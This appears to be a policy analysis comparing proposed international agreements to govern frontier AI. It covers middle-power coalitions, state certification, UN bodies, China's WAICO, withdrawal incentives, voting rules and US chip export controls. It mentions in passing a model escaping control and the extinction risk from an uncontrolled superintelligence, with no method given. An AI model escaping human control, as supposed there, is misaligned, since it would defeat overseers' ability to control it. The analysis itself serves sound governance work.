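A rival proposal would have middle powers begin on their own, with a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence. Its supporters argue that these countries can neither win the race to build it nor persuade a superpower to stop. The usual alternative is for middle powers to ally with one superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins, but this does not reduce the risk that nobody can control the superintelligence.

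Members would agree in advance which kinds of AI research are too dangerous and which trade penalties to impose in response, so that they all act together. Companies would have no vote. A separate system, such as MIRI's, would check chips and training. The United States and China could join later, and supporters hope each would eventually prefer membership to isolation.

The obligations would begin once members account for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. A government could sign early without having to confront a superpower alongside only a few small allies. The table applies this threshold to possible coalitions, using rounded World Bank figures for 2024, with GDP at market exchange rates.

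| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Activates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 17% | 6% | No |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| The six rich members above, plus Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria | 31% | 19% | No |
| The same nine, plus Brazil | 33% | 21% | Yes |

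Rich countries can pass the GDP test on their own, but they need large developing countries to pass the population test. India has about 18% of the world's people. If it refused to join, the rich members in the table would need all four of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, or a longer list of smaller countries. Any of those four could then hold out for concessions. India would have more leverage to do the same, because its membership would replace all four.

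The EU and India together would narrowly pass both tests. If France or Germany stayed out, the coalition would fall below 20% of world GDP. A convener would be wise to recruit a few more members before relying on them.

The population test gives poorer countries a say over whether the agreement starts, which the Track 1 list does not. However, neither GDP nor population measures control over AI. The Netherlands has about 1% of world GDP and 0.2% of the population, yet the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The agreement could take effect without the Netherlands and have little power over chip production. The Montreal Protocol used a more direct test, requiring ratification by states that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the restricted chemicals. An AI agreement could add a similar test for chip-making equipment or computing power.

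Critics also doubt that the coalition would hold together long enough to take effect. Washington could offer one member a trade deal and threaten to reduce military support for another, and each would have to resist alone. Members might agree to share the losses from retaliation, but Japan and Poland depend on American protection in a way that Brazil does not. The penalties might also come too late to stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is near.

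### Certifying states instead of companies

The treaties above limit AI research directly. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, put more weight on how each state regulates its own companies. They propose an International AI Organization that would check countries' laws and regulators and certify the countries that meet minimum standards, leaving individual companies and models to national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits how governments oversee airlines.

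Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export specialized chips and other inputs to those states. After a transition period, the organization could require every certified state to enforce these bans as a condition of keeping its certificate.

That last condition gives states a reason to enforce the ban. Suppose a certified state gets trade worth 3 from an uncertified country and trade worth 1 from each of nine other certified states. Enforcing the ban means giving up the 3, so the state would rather leave that to the others. But if refusing also means losing its certificate, it would lose the 9 in trade with the other members, so it will enforce the ban. Members could escape the duty only by refusing together. If trade with the uncertified country were worth 12, however, the state would rather lose its certificate.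 The system would therefore work better against a small holdout than against the United States or China.

The organization's board would include frontier states, other states, technical experts and people from civil society. A core group would draft the structure with comments from all UN members and aim to finish within six months of a summit. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a few states could begin alone, partly because the prospect of a smaller club might make a wider group more willing to agree.

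Companies would be consulted when the standards were written and would then answer to their own regulators. Foreign inspectors would see fewer company secrets than under direct international inspection. A country without enough specialists could ask the organization to monitor its companies. Two of the 12 authors worked at Microsoft, although the report says it does not necessarily represent their employers' views.

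The scheme excludes no state by name, but it does not cover military AI. This makes agreement easier but leaves a large gap, since a government could continue a dangerous project under its defence ministry. The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can check where a car was made, but not whether its designers used an uncertified model. A ban on AI services or chips would be easier to enforce than one on every product developed using AI.

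States could also recognize each other's certificates without a central organization. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out that international accreditation networks already have mechanisms for this, but still have to extend them to AI. In choosing a partner, a country might look for the indicators in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which include a signed arrangement for regulatory cooperation on AI, joint investigations or shared information since 2024, and rules that cover AI services from abroad. A signed memorandum is weak evidence on its own, because it doesn't show that a regulator has the staff to examine a developer.

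### A partnership led by the United States

The coalition that Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported at Évian is the least developed of these designs. It has no agreed text, so its membership and voting rules are still undecided. The US government would probably have the most power, because it can give orders to the leading American developers. The companies would help write common standards, and China would not be a member.

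American allies would probably gain a place in the talks through what they can supply. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, thinks that American companies are likely to develop superintelligence and that other countries could fall far behind. It advises democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, to help the United States compete with China and to use its need for their help as leverage. An ally might build data centres or provide chip-making equipment in return for guaranteed access to frontier models.

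The guarantee is the weak part of this bargain. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar non-Americans from two models in June 2026, the order also covered citizens of allied countries. An ally that had already built the data centres could do little about a second order. Allies would be safer trading in stages, for example by delivering more equipment only while access continued, and settling these terms before the American lead grew.

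Such a partnership could agree on tests quickly, because its members already share intelligence and trade in chips. It would do less to restrain the race, since one of its purposes is to stay ahead of China. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* criticizes Washington for "strong-arm tactics" in its technology diplomacy. It is equally critical of Beijing, which it says puts its economic and strategic interests before AI safety. The paper's hope is a reluctant coalition of middle-tier countries.

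### The two United Nations bodies

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to any state, whatever its political system and whether or not it has a frontier developer. United Nations (2026) describes it as a platform for all governments and relevant stakeholders. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate, which is to discuss cooperation, share lessons and support open discussions that help close digital divides, and does not include setting limits on AI.

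After an open call for candidates, the UN Secretary-General recommended 40 experts for the Scientific Panel, and the General Assembly appointed them. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could vote against the panel but not stop it. Relying on the Assembly also means that no government or developer has to give the panel confidential information.

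The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes the two bodies as interlinked. The first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, began with the panel's annual report. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments then had two hours to speak on the benefits of AI, and other participants had one. Two hours is enough for 40 three-minute speeches, but 163 countries had sent delegations.

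Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that the organizers invited companies and civil society, as well as governments, to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. Campaign groups and companies also met separately in Geneva immediately after the Dialogue. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says this meeting drew on submissions its community had made since February, and participants heard from the co-chairs.

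CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organizations attended the dialogue. The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, who saw four areas of "emerging convergence". UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the first as a belief that AI holds great promise if countries weigh the risks and build their own capacity. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. The summary also recorded calls for more investment in all three.

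Calls for investment do not oblige any government to pay. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still consider the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other routes to cooperation narrow. Countries outside the AI frontier can use it to say what they need, and the drafters of a stricter agreement can learn which terms those countries would find hard to accept. The Dialogue would be a poor place to negotiate that agreement because it meets for only two days a year.

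### China's organization for sovereign states

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) admits sovereign states whatever their political values, so a government that other clubs would reject over its human rights record can join. This rule also avoids the argument over membership criteria that Track 1 would face. It presumably excludes Taiwan, despite its chip industry, because China does not recognize Taiwan as a state.

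None of the 38 founders is from the G7 or the EU. They are fully bound only once they approve the agreement at home, so the final membership could be smaller.

Because any state can join, membership doesn't show how well a state oversees its developers. Critics also question China's motives. The Asia Research Institute complains that China's plan for global AI governance uses the UN and similar bodies to promote Chinese standards and ties to Chinese companies. A poor country may accept that if it would otherwise get no help.

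### The designs side by side

| Design | Who decides | Part for companies | Who starts outside | How a state joins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track summits | Track 1 members and the host | Members or observers in Track 1 | Most countries, from the core track | Meets criteria for Track 1, or is invited to Track 2 | Disputed criteria |
| MIRI's agreement | United States and China, by consensus | No seat on the council | All others, from the council | Accepts the limits; the council decides who joins it | Two vetoes and few assurances for the rest |
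| Middle-power agreement | Member states, largely through penalties fixed in advance | No vote | The United States and China | Signs; duties begin at both 20% thresholds | Members are open to pressure one by one |
| Certification of states | A mixed board | Consulted on standards | Uncertified states; military AI | Passes a review of its laws and regulators | Weak against a large economy |
| US-led partnership | Unsettled; probably Washington with allies | Help to write standards | China | Probably by supplying something useful | Access depends on Washington |
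| UN Dialogue and Panel | Governments discuss; experts settle findings | Speak, send submissions, may co-chair themes | No UN member | Already belongs through the UN | No binding decisions |
| WAICO | Member states, by two-thirds if needed | May donate | All G7 and EU states, by their own choice | Approves the founding agreement | Chinese influence; no American developer covered |

### Choosing a design for three aims

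For a convener who wants a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, the second step of MIRI's path fits best, because the United States and China can start without agreeing on superintelligence or writing a treaty. Two governments need one link, while the 16 members of Track 1 would need 120 to connect every pair directly. A central office would need 16, but it would delay each warning, and all the members would have to trust it. The convener could begin with the two largest powers and let other countries copy the procedure. The convener should consult developers on what counts as an incident, since their engineers would make the first report.

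Track 1 is a better choice for shared tests. It would include China and most of the countries with leading developers, and the memo proposes technical meetings between the annual summits. The developers should be observers. They could explain how a test for biological weapons risks works and where it fails, and government institutes in two or three countries could run it and compare results. The UN panel could then explain to everyone else the findings that are safe to publish. An allied partnership might finish sooner, but China could dismiss its tests because it had no chance to question them.

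Certification should wait until different laboratories get similar results from the same test. Otherwise, states would restrict trade based on scores that nobody trusted.

A limit on training requires the United States and China to make decisions together, so MIRI's council is the closest fit, but its draft terms would make it hard to recruit other states. The technical body could approve medium-sized training runs, so a German university would not need separate permission from Washington and Beijing. States that control essential equipment, such as the Netherlands, could vote on the rules for that equipment. The United States and China would keep their vetoes over the main limit, because neither is likely to accept the limit without a veto.

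If Washington or Beijing refuses, the main alternative is an agreement among middle powers, and the convener should approach the EU and India first. Governments could sign this agreement while talks with Washington and Beijing continued, because their duties would begin only when the coalition had passed both thresholds.

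## Keeping a reluctant party in without emptying the agreement

A government that has signed an agreement can change its mind later, and it stays only as long as it expects to gain more from staying than from leaving. A convener therefore has to consider what each party will want in the third or fifth year, when its technology, leaders and rivals may all have changed.

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier illustrates this if its payoffs are counted per year. Each party gets 3 while both hold back, 4 if it races while its rival still holds back, and 1 once both race. If the rival takes *d* years to notice and respond, a party with *n* years of the agreement left gets 3*n* by staying and 4*d* + (*n* − *d*) by leaving. Staying is better when *n* is more than 1.5 times *d*. With a response time of one year, a party gets 15 by staying and 8 by leaving if five years remain, but 3 by staying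 and 4 by leaving if only one year remains.

If each side expects the other to race in the agreement's last year whatever happens, neither can secure the other's later restraint by holding back the year before. That removes a reason to hold back in that year too, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, so a fixed end date is risky. Scher and colleagues would instead keep their halt on superintelligence until certain conditions are met, which may include a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years. An agreement without an end date can still unravel if its members start to believe it will soon collapse.

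Leaving can also become more attractive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a secret project would need about 1/81 of the original amount. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as training.

### Benefits that stop when a party leaves

A payment gives a party a reason to stay only if the party would lose it by leaving. A government paid $5 billion on signing has no financial reason to stay the next day, but one paid $1 billion a year does.

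Scholefield and colleagues review three incentives: a joint research laboratory, a share in the benefits of AI, and trade. They consider the last two the most promising. Shared benefits may even appeal to leading states, which could gain new markets for their products. Their case for trade relies on a study that found treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. That evidence may overstate how well trade works as an incentive, since governments often sign trade agreements they already want to keep.

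Chips are an awkward benefit to offer because the supplier can't take them back. A party that receives a million chips and then leaves the agreement is better equipped to race than before it joined. Rented computing time is safer, since the supplier can end it. Smaller deliveries also help. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) argued that selling millions could upend the AI race, but that the effects would be far less dramatic if the administration limited the numbers and used each shipment as leverage. Shipments provide leverage only if the buyer wants the chips, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own industry.

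Access to models is easier to withdraw, but doing so sends customers elsewhere. The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models lasted about 18 days, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, and in that time the startup Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, Chinese models' share of use by American firms rose from about 11% before February to over 30%. The order cannot explain all of that rise, because the Chinese models were also 60–90% cheaper. Still, a government that has lost access once will want a substitute before it relies on access again.

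### Limits that leave room to catch up

Some limits would keep the trailing side behind for as long as they lasted. A freeze on new chips or an equal percentage cut in computing power would preserve the American advantage of roughly five to one. A common ceiling on the size of training runs would let the trailing side catch up, because it could keep increasing the size of its runs until it reached the ceiling.

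ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. If an agreement capped AI at today's American level, Chinese developers might catch up in about that time. If both sides instead worked at half speed, seven months' worth of progress would take Chinese developers 14 months, and the Americans would still be advancing.

The common ceiling is easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington. According to NDTV, Dario Amodei's September essay in favour of pacing also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Chinese commentators noticed, and in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua argues that American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep running. Global Times is state media, but Amodei's wording gives the suspicion some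 basis.

ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that slowing down may hurt the United States less than many people think. Chinese developers benefit from following closely behind American ones, for example by copying models' answers or using methods that others have shown to work. Without that help, ChinaTalk estimates, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This makes it easier for Washington to stay in an agreement on release delays, but such an agreement could also leave China in second place.

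A trailing state may also fear what the leader would do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could show its rivals that powerful American AI would not threaten their existence. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that AI models are meant to follow. Current training methods do not reliably make models follow such specifications, and a rival would have to verify that the models complied. The paper adds that an agreement between several countries may allow stronger forms of restraint than a promise by one.

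### Starting together and getting early warning

A party that begins its duties first is vulnerable until the others follow. Phasing in the duties limits that risk. For example, the United States and China could both hold back new frontier models for 60 days of testing, starting on the same date, and begin limiting training only after each had confirmed that the other had complied. If one cheated, the other would have complied alone for at most one phase.

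The US and Chinese governments already have some of the controls an agreement would need. The US has an unofficial licensing scheme. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting access to approved users, and that it could adapt its existing review of AI-generated content to check for safety. Each government built its controls partly out of fear of the other, so the two would need common tests before these controls could support an agreement.

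Early warning makes leaving less attractive because it shortens the departing party's head start. In the example above, if the rival could respond within two months instead of a year, staying would remain the better choice until the last three months.

Inspections can also put a state off an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on Coe and Vaynman's work on why arms control is rare to argue that a state may prefer an arms race if inspections would expose its military secrets as well as breaches. Verification should therefore be limited to a narrow question, such as whether a data centre is carrying out a prohibited training run, and reveal as little else as possible.

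Less intrusive steps could come first. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) calls for each side to see enough of what the other fears, and how it manages those risks, that suspicion doesn't become an excuse to rush. There is much to improve, since only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year, according to the research group Concordia AI, which the article cites.

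### Making departure slow

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that withdraws goes through a twelve-month wind-down and must help the others confirm that it will be unable to build prohibited systems after it leaves. The departing state therefore gains no head start, and the others have a year to persuade it to stay or prepare their response.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much weaker on this point. A state must give three months' notice before leaving, but it does not have to give up what it built as a member. North Korea still had its reactor and spent fuel when it announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and it tested a bomb in October 2006.

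A government determined to race would probably refuse to dismantle its data centres during the wind-down. The clause would still be useful, because the refusal would be an open breach rather than a lawful departure, and the other parties could respond at once. The drawback is that a government that fears being trapped may not sign. The United States Senate, for example, would probably object to a clause that let foreign inspectors oversee the dismantling of American data centres after the country had decided to withdraw. The convener could ask for a shorter notice period in the early phases, when less is at stake, and lengthen it as the duties become stricter.

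### Whether to threaten trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious target for throttling is the trade Chinese developers depend on, above all in foreign chips.

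A country will stay in an agreement only if it values the deal more than going its own way. Suppose China values going its own way at 5, a deal that keeps it second at 3, and a deal that lets it catch up at 4. Without a threat, it refuses both deals. If throttling would lower the value of going its own way to 3.5, China would still refuse the first deal but accept the second. This is why the argument has two halves, with Washington needing both the threat and the better offer.

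Some evidence suggests that carrying out the threat would hurt China. Chinese officials publicly insist that the country has no interest in American chips, but analysts privately admit that its AI companies would suffer greatly without them, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. In November 2026 the United States restricted overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks technology shares in Hong Kong, fell 13% in two weeks.

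It is less clear that Washington would carry out the threat. China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American industry needs to make missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan told NDTV that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. Donald Trump backed down from his trade war in 2025 after China retaliated, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Beijing may expect him to back down again.

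Several American analysts, Singer among them, oppose trading technology for safety promises at all. Third Way's *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing* argues against using access to technology as a bargaining chip in any negotiation with China. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes. Their position has a sound basis, because China would keep the chips even if it later broke its promise. The Korea Times adds that governments should not bargain over existential risks and should keep safety talks separate from economic competition.

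Both positions rely on strict export controls, but they differ over what China should get for complying. A threat to restrict trade persuades China only if compliance would prevent the restriction, so Washington would have to leave open some trade that it could have closed. This is a mild form of the exchange that the critics reject. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) described a similar middle course as a "strategy of leverage", which uses exports of American AI to obtain concessions.

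The critics might tolerate a version that kept all existing controls and promised only to hold back specified new ones while China complied. China would receive no additional chips. However, Washington has been imposing new controls for other reasons, which leaves it fewer to threaten. GZERO Media links the November rule to a scandal over Nvidia's alleged dealings with a Chinese spy, rather than to any broken promise about AI, and expects Congress to add further controls to the annual defence bill. A president cannot offer to lift a restriction that Congress has made compulsory. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as facing a choice between deals with China and strict enforcement, and expects a compromise. That would give Washington the leverage Goldstein and Salib want only if it told Beijing in advance which acts would tighten or relax the controls.

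### How voting rules change a reluctant party's power

A convener can also keep every party in by asking for less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that rivalry between great powers reduces ambitious AI proposals to minimal pledges. Its example is the G7's Hiroshima Process, in which companies' risk reports are voluntary so that no country holds back its own industry.

The decision rule affects how far a reluctant party can weaken the terms. Suppose five states want developers to wait 12, 9, 6, 3 and 1 months before releasing a new model. The state that wants one month would leave if it had to accept more than four months.

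| Decision rule | Waiting period | What the fifth state does |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 month for all, if the others prefer that to nothing | Stays and sets the terms |
| Majority vote | 6 months for all | Leaves |
| Majority vote with a free opt-out | 6 months for four states, none for the fifth | Stays in name, and its developers release first |
| Majority vote with a limited exception | 6 months for four states, 4 for the fifth | Stays and accepts a real duty |

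When decisions require consensus, the party that cares least about a rule has the most power over it, as the oil producers showed in the plastics talks. A majority vote can produce a better rule, but the rule will apply only to the parties that stay in the agreement.

Opt-outs avoid this choice, but they leave the objecting party free to ignore the rule. Members of the International Whaling Commission can escape a decision by objecting to it in time. When the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, Norway objected. The opt-out kept Norway in the commission, but it still hunts whales commercially. Japan dropped its own objection under American pressure and was bound by the moratorium for about three decades, until it left the commission in 2019.

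Parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both developing and other countries, and the new limits bind every party. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI agreement could similarly let a large majority lower an existing limit on training runs as algorithms improve, but apply a new kind of restriction only to parties that consent to it. A reluctant state would then know when it joined what the others could impose on it without its consent.

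### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights shows what a convener may give up to attract a powerful outsider. The council's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. If the Europeans wanted the non-members to sign, they could not simply outvote them.

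The United States first influenced how the negotiations were run. In early 2023, at its request, negotiators moved drafting into a closed group of states that might become parties. Campaign groups and companies could still attend plenary meetings as observers, but they could no longer watch governments bargain over each sentence. Closed drafting helps delegations make concessions without embarrassment, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to find out who asked for a weaker text.

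The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to, while the United States and some other non-members wanted it to cover mainly public authorities. In the final text, the treaty's principles and obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The text exempts national security activities and most research and development done before a system is in use.

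Every party has to do something about risks from private companies, so the choice is not a complete opt-out. But a government could choose the second option and adopt measures much weaker than the treaty's own obligations. This matters because the leading AI developers are private companies.

In return, the Europeans got an American signature in September 2024. The United States has not ratified the convention, so it has no duty to implement it. The EU gave up less than some other countries, because its own AI Act already covered companies. The treaty could have obliged governments without such a law to write one. A better bargain would have made the concession depend on ratification. For example, the flexible option could have expired for any state that had not ratified within three years.

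### Company pledges that depend on rivals

Companies face the same pressure to leave, but they have no treaty to withdraw from. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which the company can produce whatever its rivals do.

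A pledge of this kind restrains developers least when the race is closest. If three developers are two months apart and each would pause only with a six-month lead, none will pause, however dangerous their models become. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, and that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one the company would break under pressure. The Center for American Progress notes that Anthropic still thinks the world would benefit from a lawful industry-wide arrangement.

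Companies could make their conditions more useful by tying them to rivals' promises instead of to a lead over those rivals. Each could agree to pause once named competitors have signed and an outside evaluator has confirmed that they are ready to comply. This would reassure a company that wanted to pause but feared doing so alone. Competition law might forbid such an agreement without government approval, and any named company could block the pause by refusing to sign.

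A government can use domestic law to regulate companies without every company's consent. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to require a licence for training AI models above a set amount of computation. Companies that rent out computing power would refuse unlicensed developers, so a developer without its own data centres would find the rule hard to evade. A government can also apply its rules to foreign companies by controlling access to its market, as the EU can by keeping out systems that break the AI Act.

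Developers will object that strict laws at home send their customers to China. ChinaTalk argues that American companies would lose revenue in a slowdown, but that it would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors. Lindy's switch to DeepSeek shows that some of it could. A government that imposes a delay could reduce this problem by applying the same tests to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. A law also lasts only as long as the government wants to enforce it, so companies' duties under domestic law need to rest on a party's duties under the agreement.

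### When to lower a party's role or let it go

A single refusal is a poor reason to push a party out, since it may have found a real fault in the text. A convener should start to consider a smaller role when several of these signs appear together:

- The party asks for a new concession after each one it receives, and carries out none of its own promises in return.
- It delays inspections of its own sites while using the information that it gets from inspecting others.
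- It blocks rules that would not apply to it.
- Its government has the legal power to make its companies comply but does not use it.
- The other parties would reduce the danger more with a strict text among themselves than with the text it will accept.

A limit on superintelligence may be worthless if either China or the United States stays out, so the other parties should tolerate more obstruction from these two than from other countries before giving up on including them.

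The Council of Europe's treatment of Russia shows how hard the judgement can be. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the council's parliamentary assembly suspended the voting rights of its Russian members. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, and the assembly restored the rights in 2019. Supporters of the decision wanted Russians to keep their access to the European Court of Human Rights, and they did for a few more years. But Russia had learned that it could regain its vote by withholding money. The council expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

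Lowering a party's role is much easier if the agreement says in advance how to do it. Under the general law of treaties, the other parties can suspend a treaty with a state that has seriously broken it, but they have to agree unanimously, so a single ally of that state can block the suspension. An AI agreement could instead remove a party's vote automatically if it refused an inspection for, say, 60 days, and return the vote once the inspection had taken place. In MIRI's design, where the United States and China each have a veto, neither would easily accept such a rule. For them the convener should set up the incident channel as a separate agreement, so that either can withdraw from the limits on training and still be obliged to warn the other when a model escapes.

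## Making an agreement hold against those left outside

A state that refuses to join an agreement, or that the others push out, can still build what the members have agreed not to build. If one outsider could endanger everyone, the members need enough time to stop it before it finishes. Suppose an outsider would take four years to build a dangerous system, and the members would need one year to notice and two more to make it stop. They could leave that state out of the agreement and still stop it with a year to spare. If it needed only two years, it would finish before they could stop it, so they could not leave it out.

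### MIRI's case for partial adoption

MIRI concedes that a halt on superintelligence cannot remove the risk entirely unless every country takes part, and that a partial halt slows the most careful states while reckless ones continue. It still thinks an incomplete coalition could work, mainly because so few companies can make AI chips.

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips. TSMC makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants, using machines that only ASML can supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. An outsider cut off from this chain would have to replace every part of it. China is trying to, but progress has been slow.

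The outsider would still have the chips it had already bought. MIRI expects that stock to lose value as chips break down and become obsolete. Members would also move their own chips into monitored data centres, so that an outsider could not rent them remotely for a banned training run.

Members would also bar their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Members would pay for safer jobs for former AI developers, which would make those developers more expensive for outsiders to hire. They would ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that foreign developers with no safety costs could not undercut members' own.

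If an outsider still seemed to be building superintelligence, the pressure would rise in stages, from diplomacy and sanctions to disruption of the project. MIRI says the draft treaty would let states take narrow military action if other methods failed.

The plan is less convincing for outsiders with very large numbers of advanced chips. MIRI considers it vital that such countries join, so the plan is not an argument for leaving out the United States or China. MIRI's historical examples are also less reassuring than it suggests. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has lived with that failure, but MIRI believes a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause human extinction.

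### Turning the same pressure on the superpowers

The middle-power agreement would use similar tools against much stronger targets. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. Members would also agree in advance on penalties that escalate from tighter export controls and targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation.

In extreme cases, members would also claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the most dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. Supporters justify this claim by saying that whoever first automates AI research could gain a lead nobody else could reverse.

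The middle powers have some leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists what American technology companies buy from Europe, Japan and South Korea, including chip-making machines, optics, silicon wafers and memory. But Brookings advises against using these supplies as pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. Withholding them would also work slowly, since the United States already has most of the world's AI computing power.

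These penalties might fail against a superpower that believes it is close to success. Suppose it values a superintelligence at 100 and thinks it has a 30% chance of building one, so continuing is worth 30 before the penalties. Suppose also that it would lose 20 for each year of isolation. It will continue if it expects to find out within one year whether it has succeeded, because it would lose only 20, but it will stop if it expects to wait three years, because it would lose 60.

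### Four years of American chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls, though "in fits and starts". For example, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

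In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese buyers. Nvidia and its rival AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips to China, and officials approved nearly 880,000 (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). The approvals ran from December to May, and it is unclear how many led to shipments (Goel 2026, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). In July the responsible official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*).

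Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains that the licences' conditions included independent testing of the chips in the United States and a limit on how many a company could ship to China, set at half the number it shipped to American customers. But Nvidia showed the draft conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which were among their intended targets, and passed on the two companies' edits, according to a congressional summary cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether officials adopted any of the edits. The same article relays a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist. Three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to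 China* that the head of the licensing agency had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Beijing then also limited the supply. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese companies had to keep most of the chips they were allowed to buy outside the mainland, and that Chinese-made chips were taking over the market. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed older chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them and gave no public explanation.

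Other chips reached Chinese developers without a licence. In December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that people were smuggling computers with restricted chips into China (Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*). One alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion worth of servers (Mint's *Nvidia chip row*).

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. It also cites a former OpenAI researcher's claim, made in a social media post, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers built their latest models on Nvidia's barred Blackwell chips.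 That claim deserves caution until someone else confirms it.

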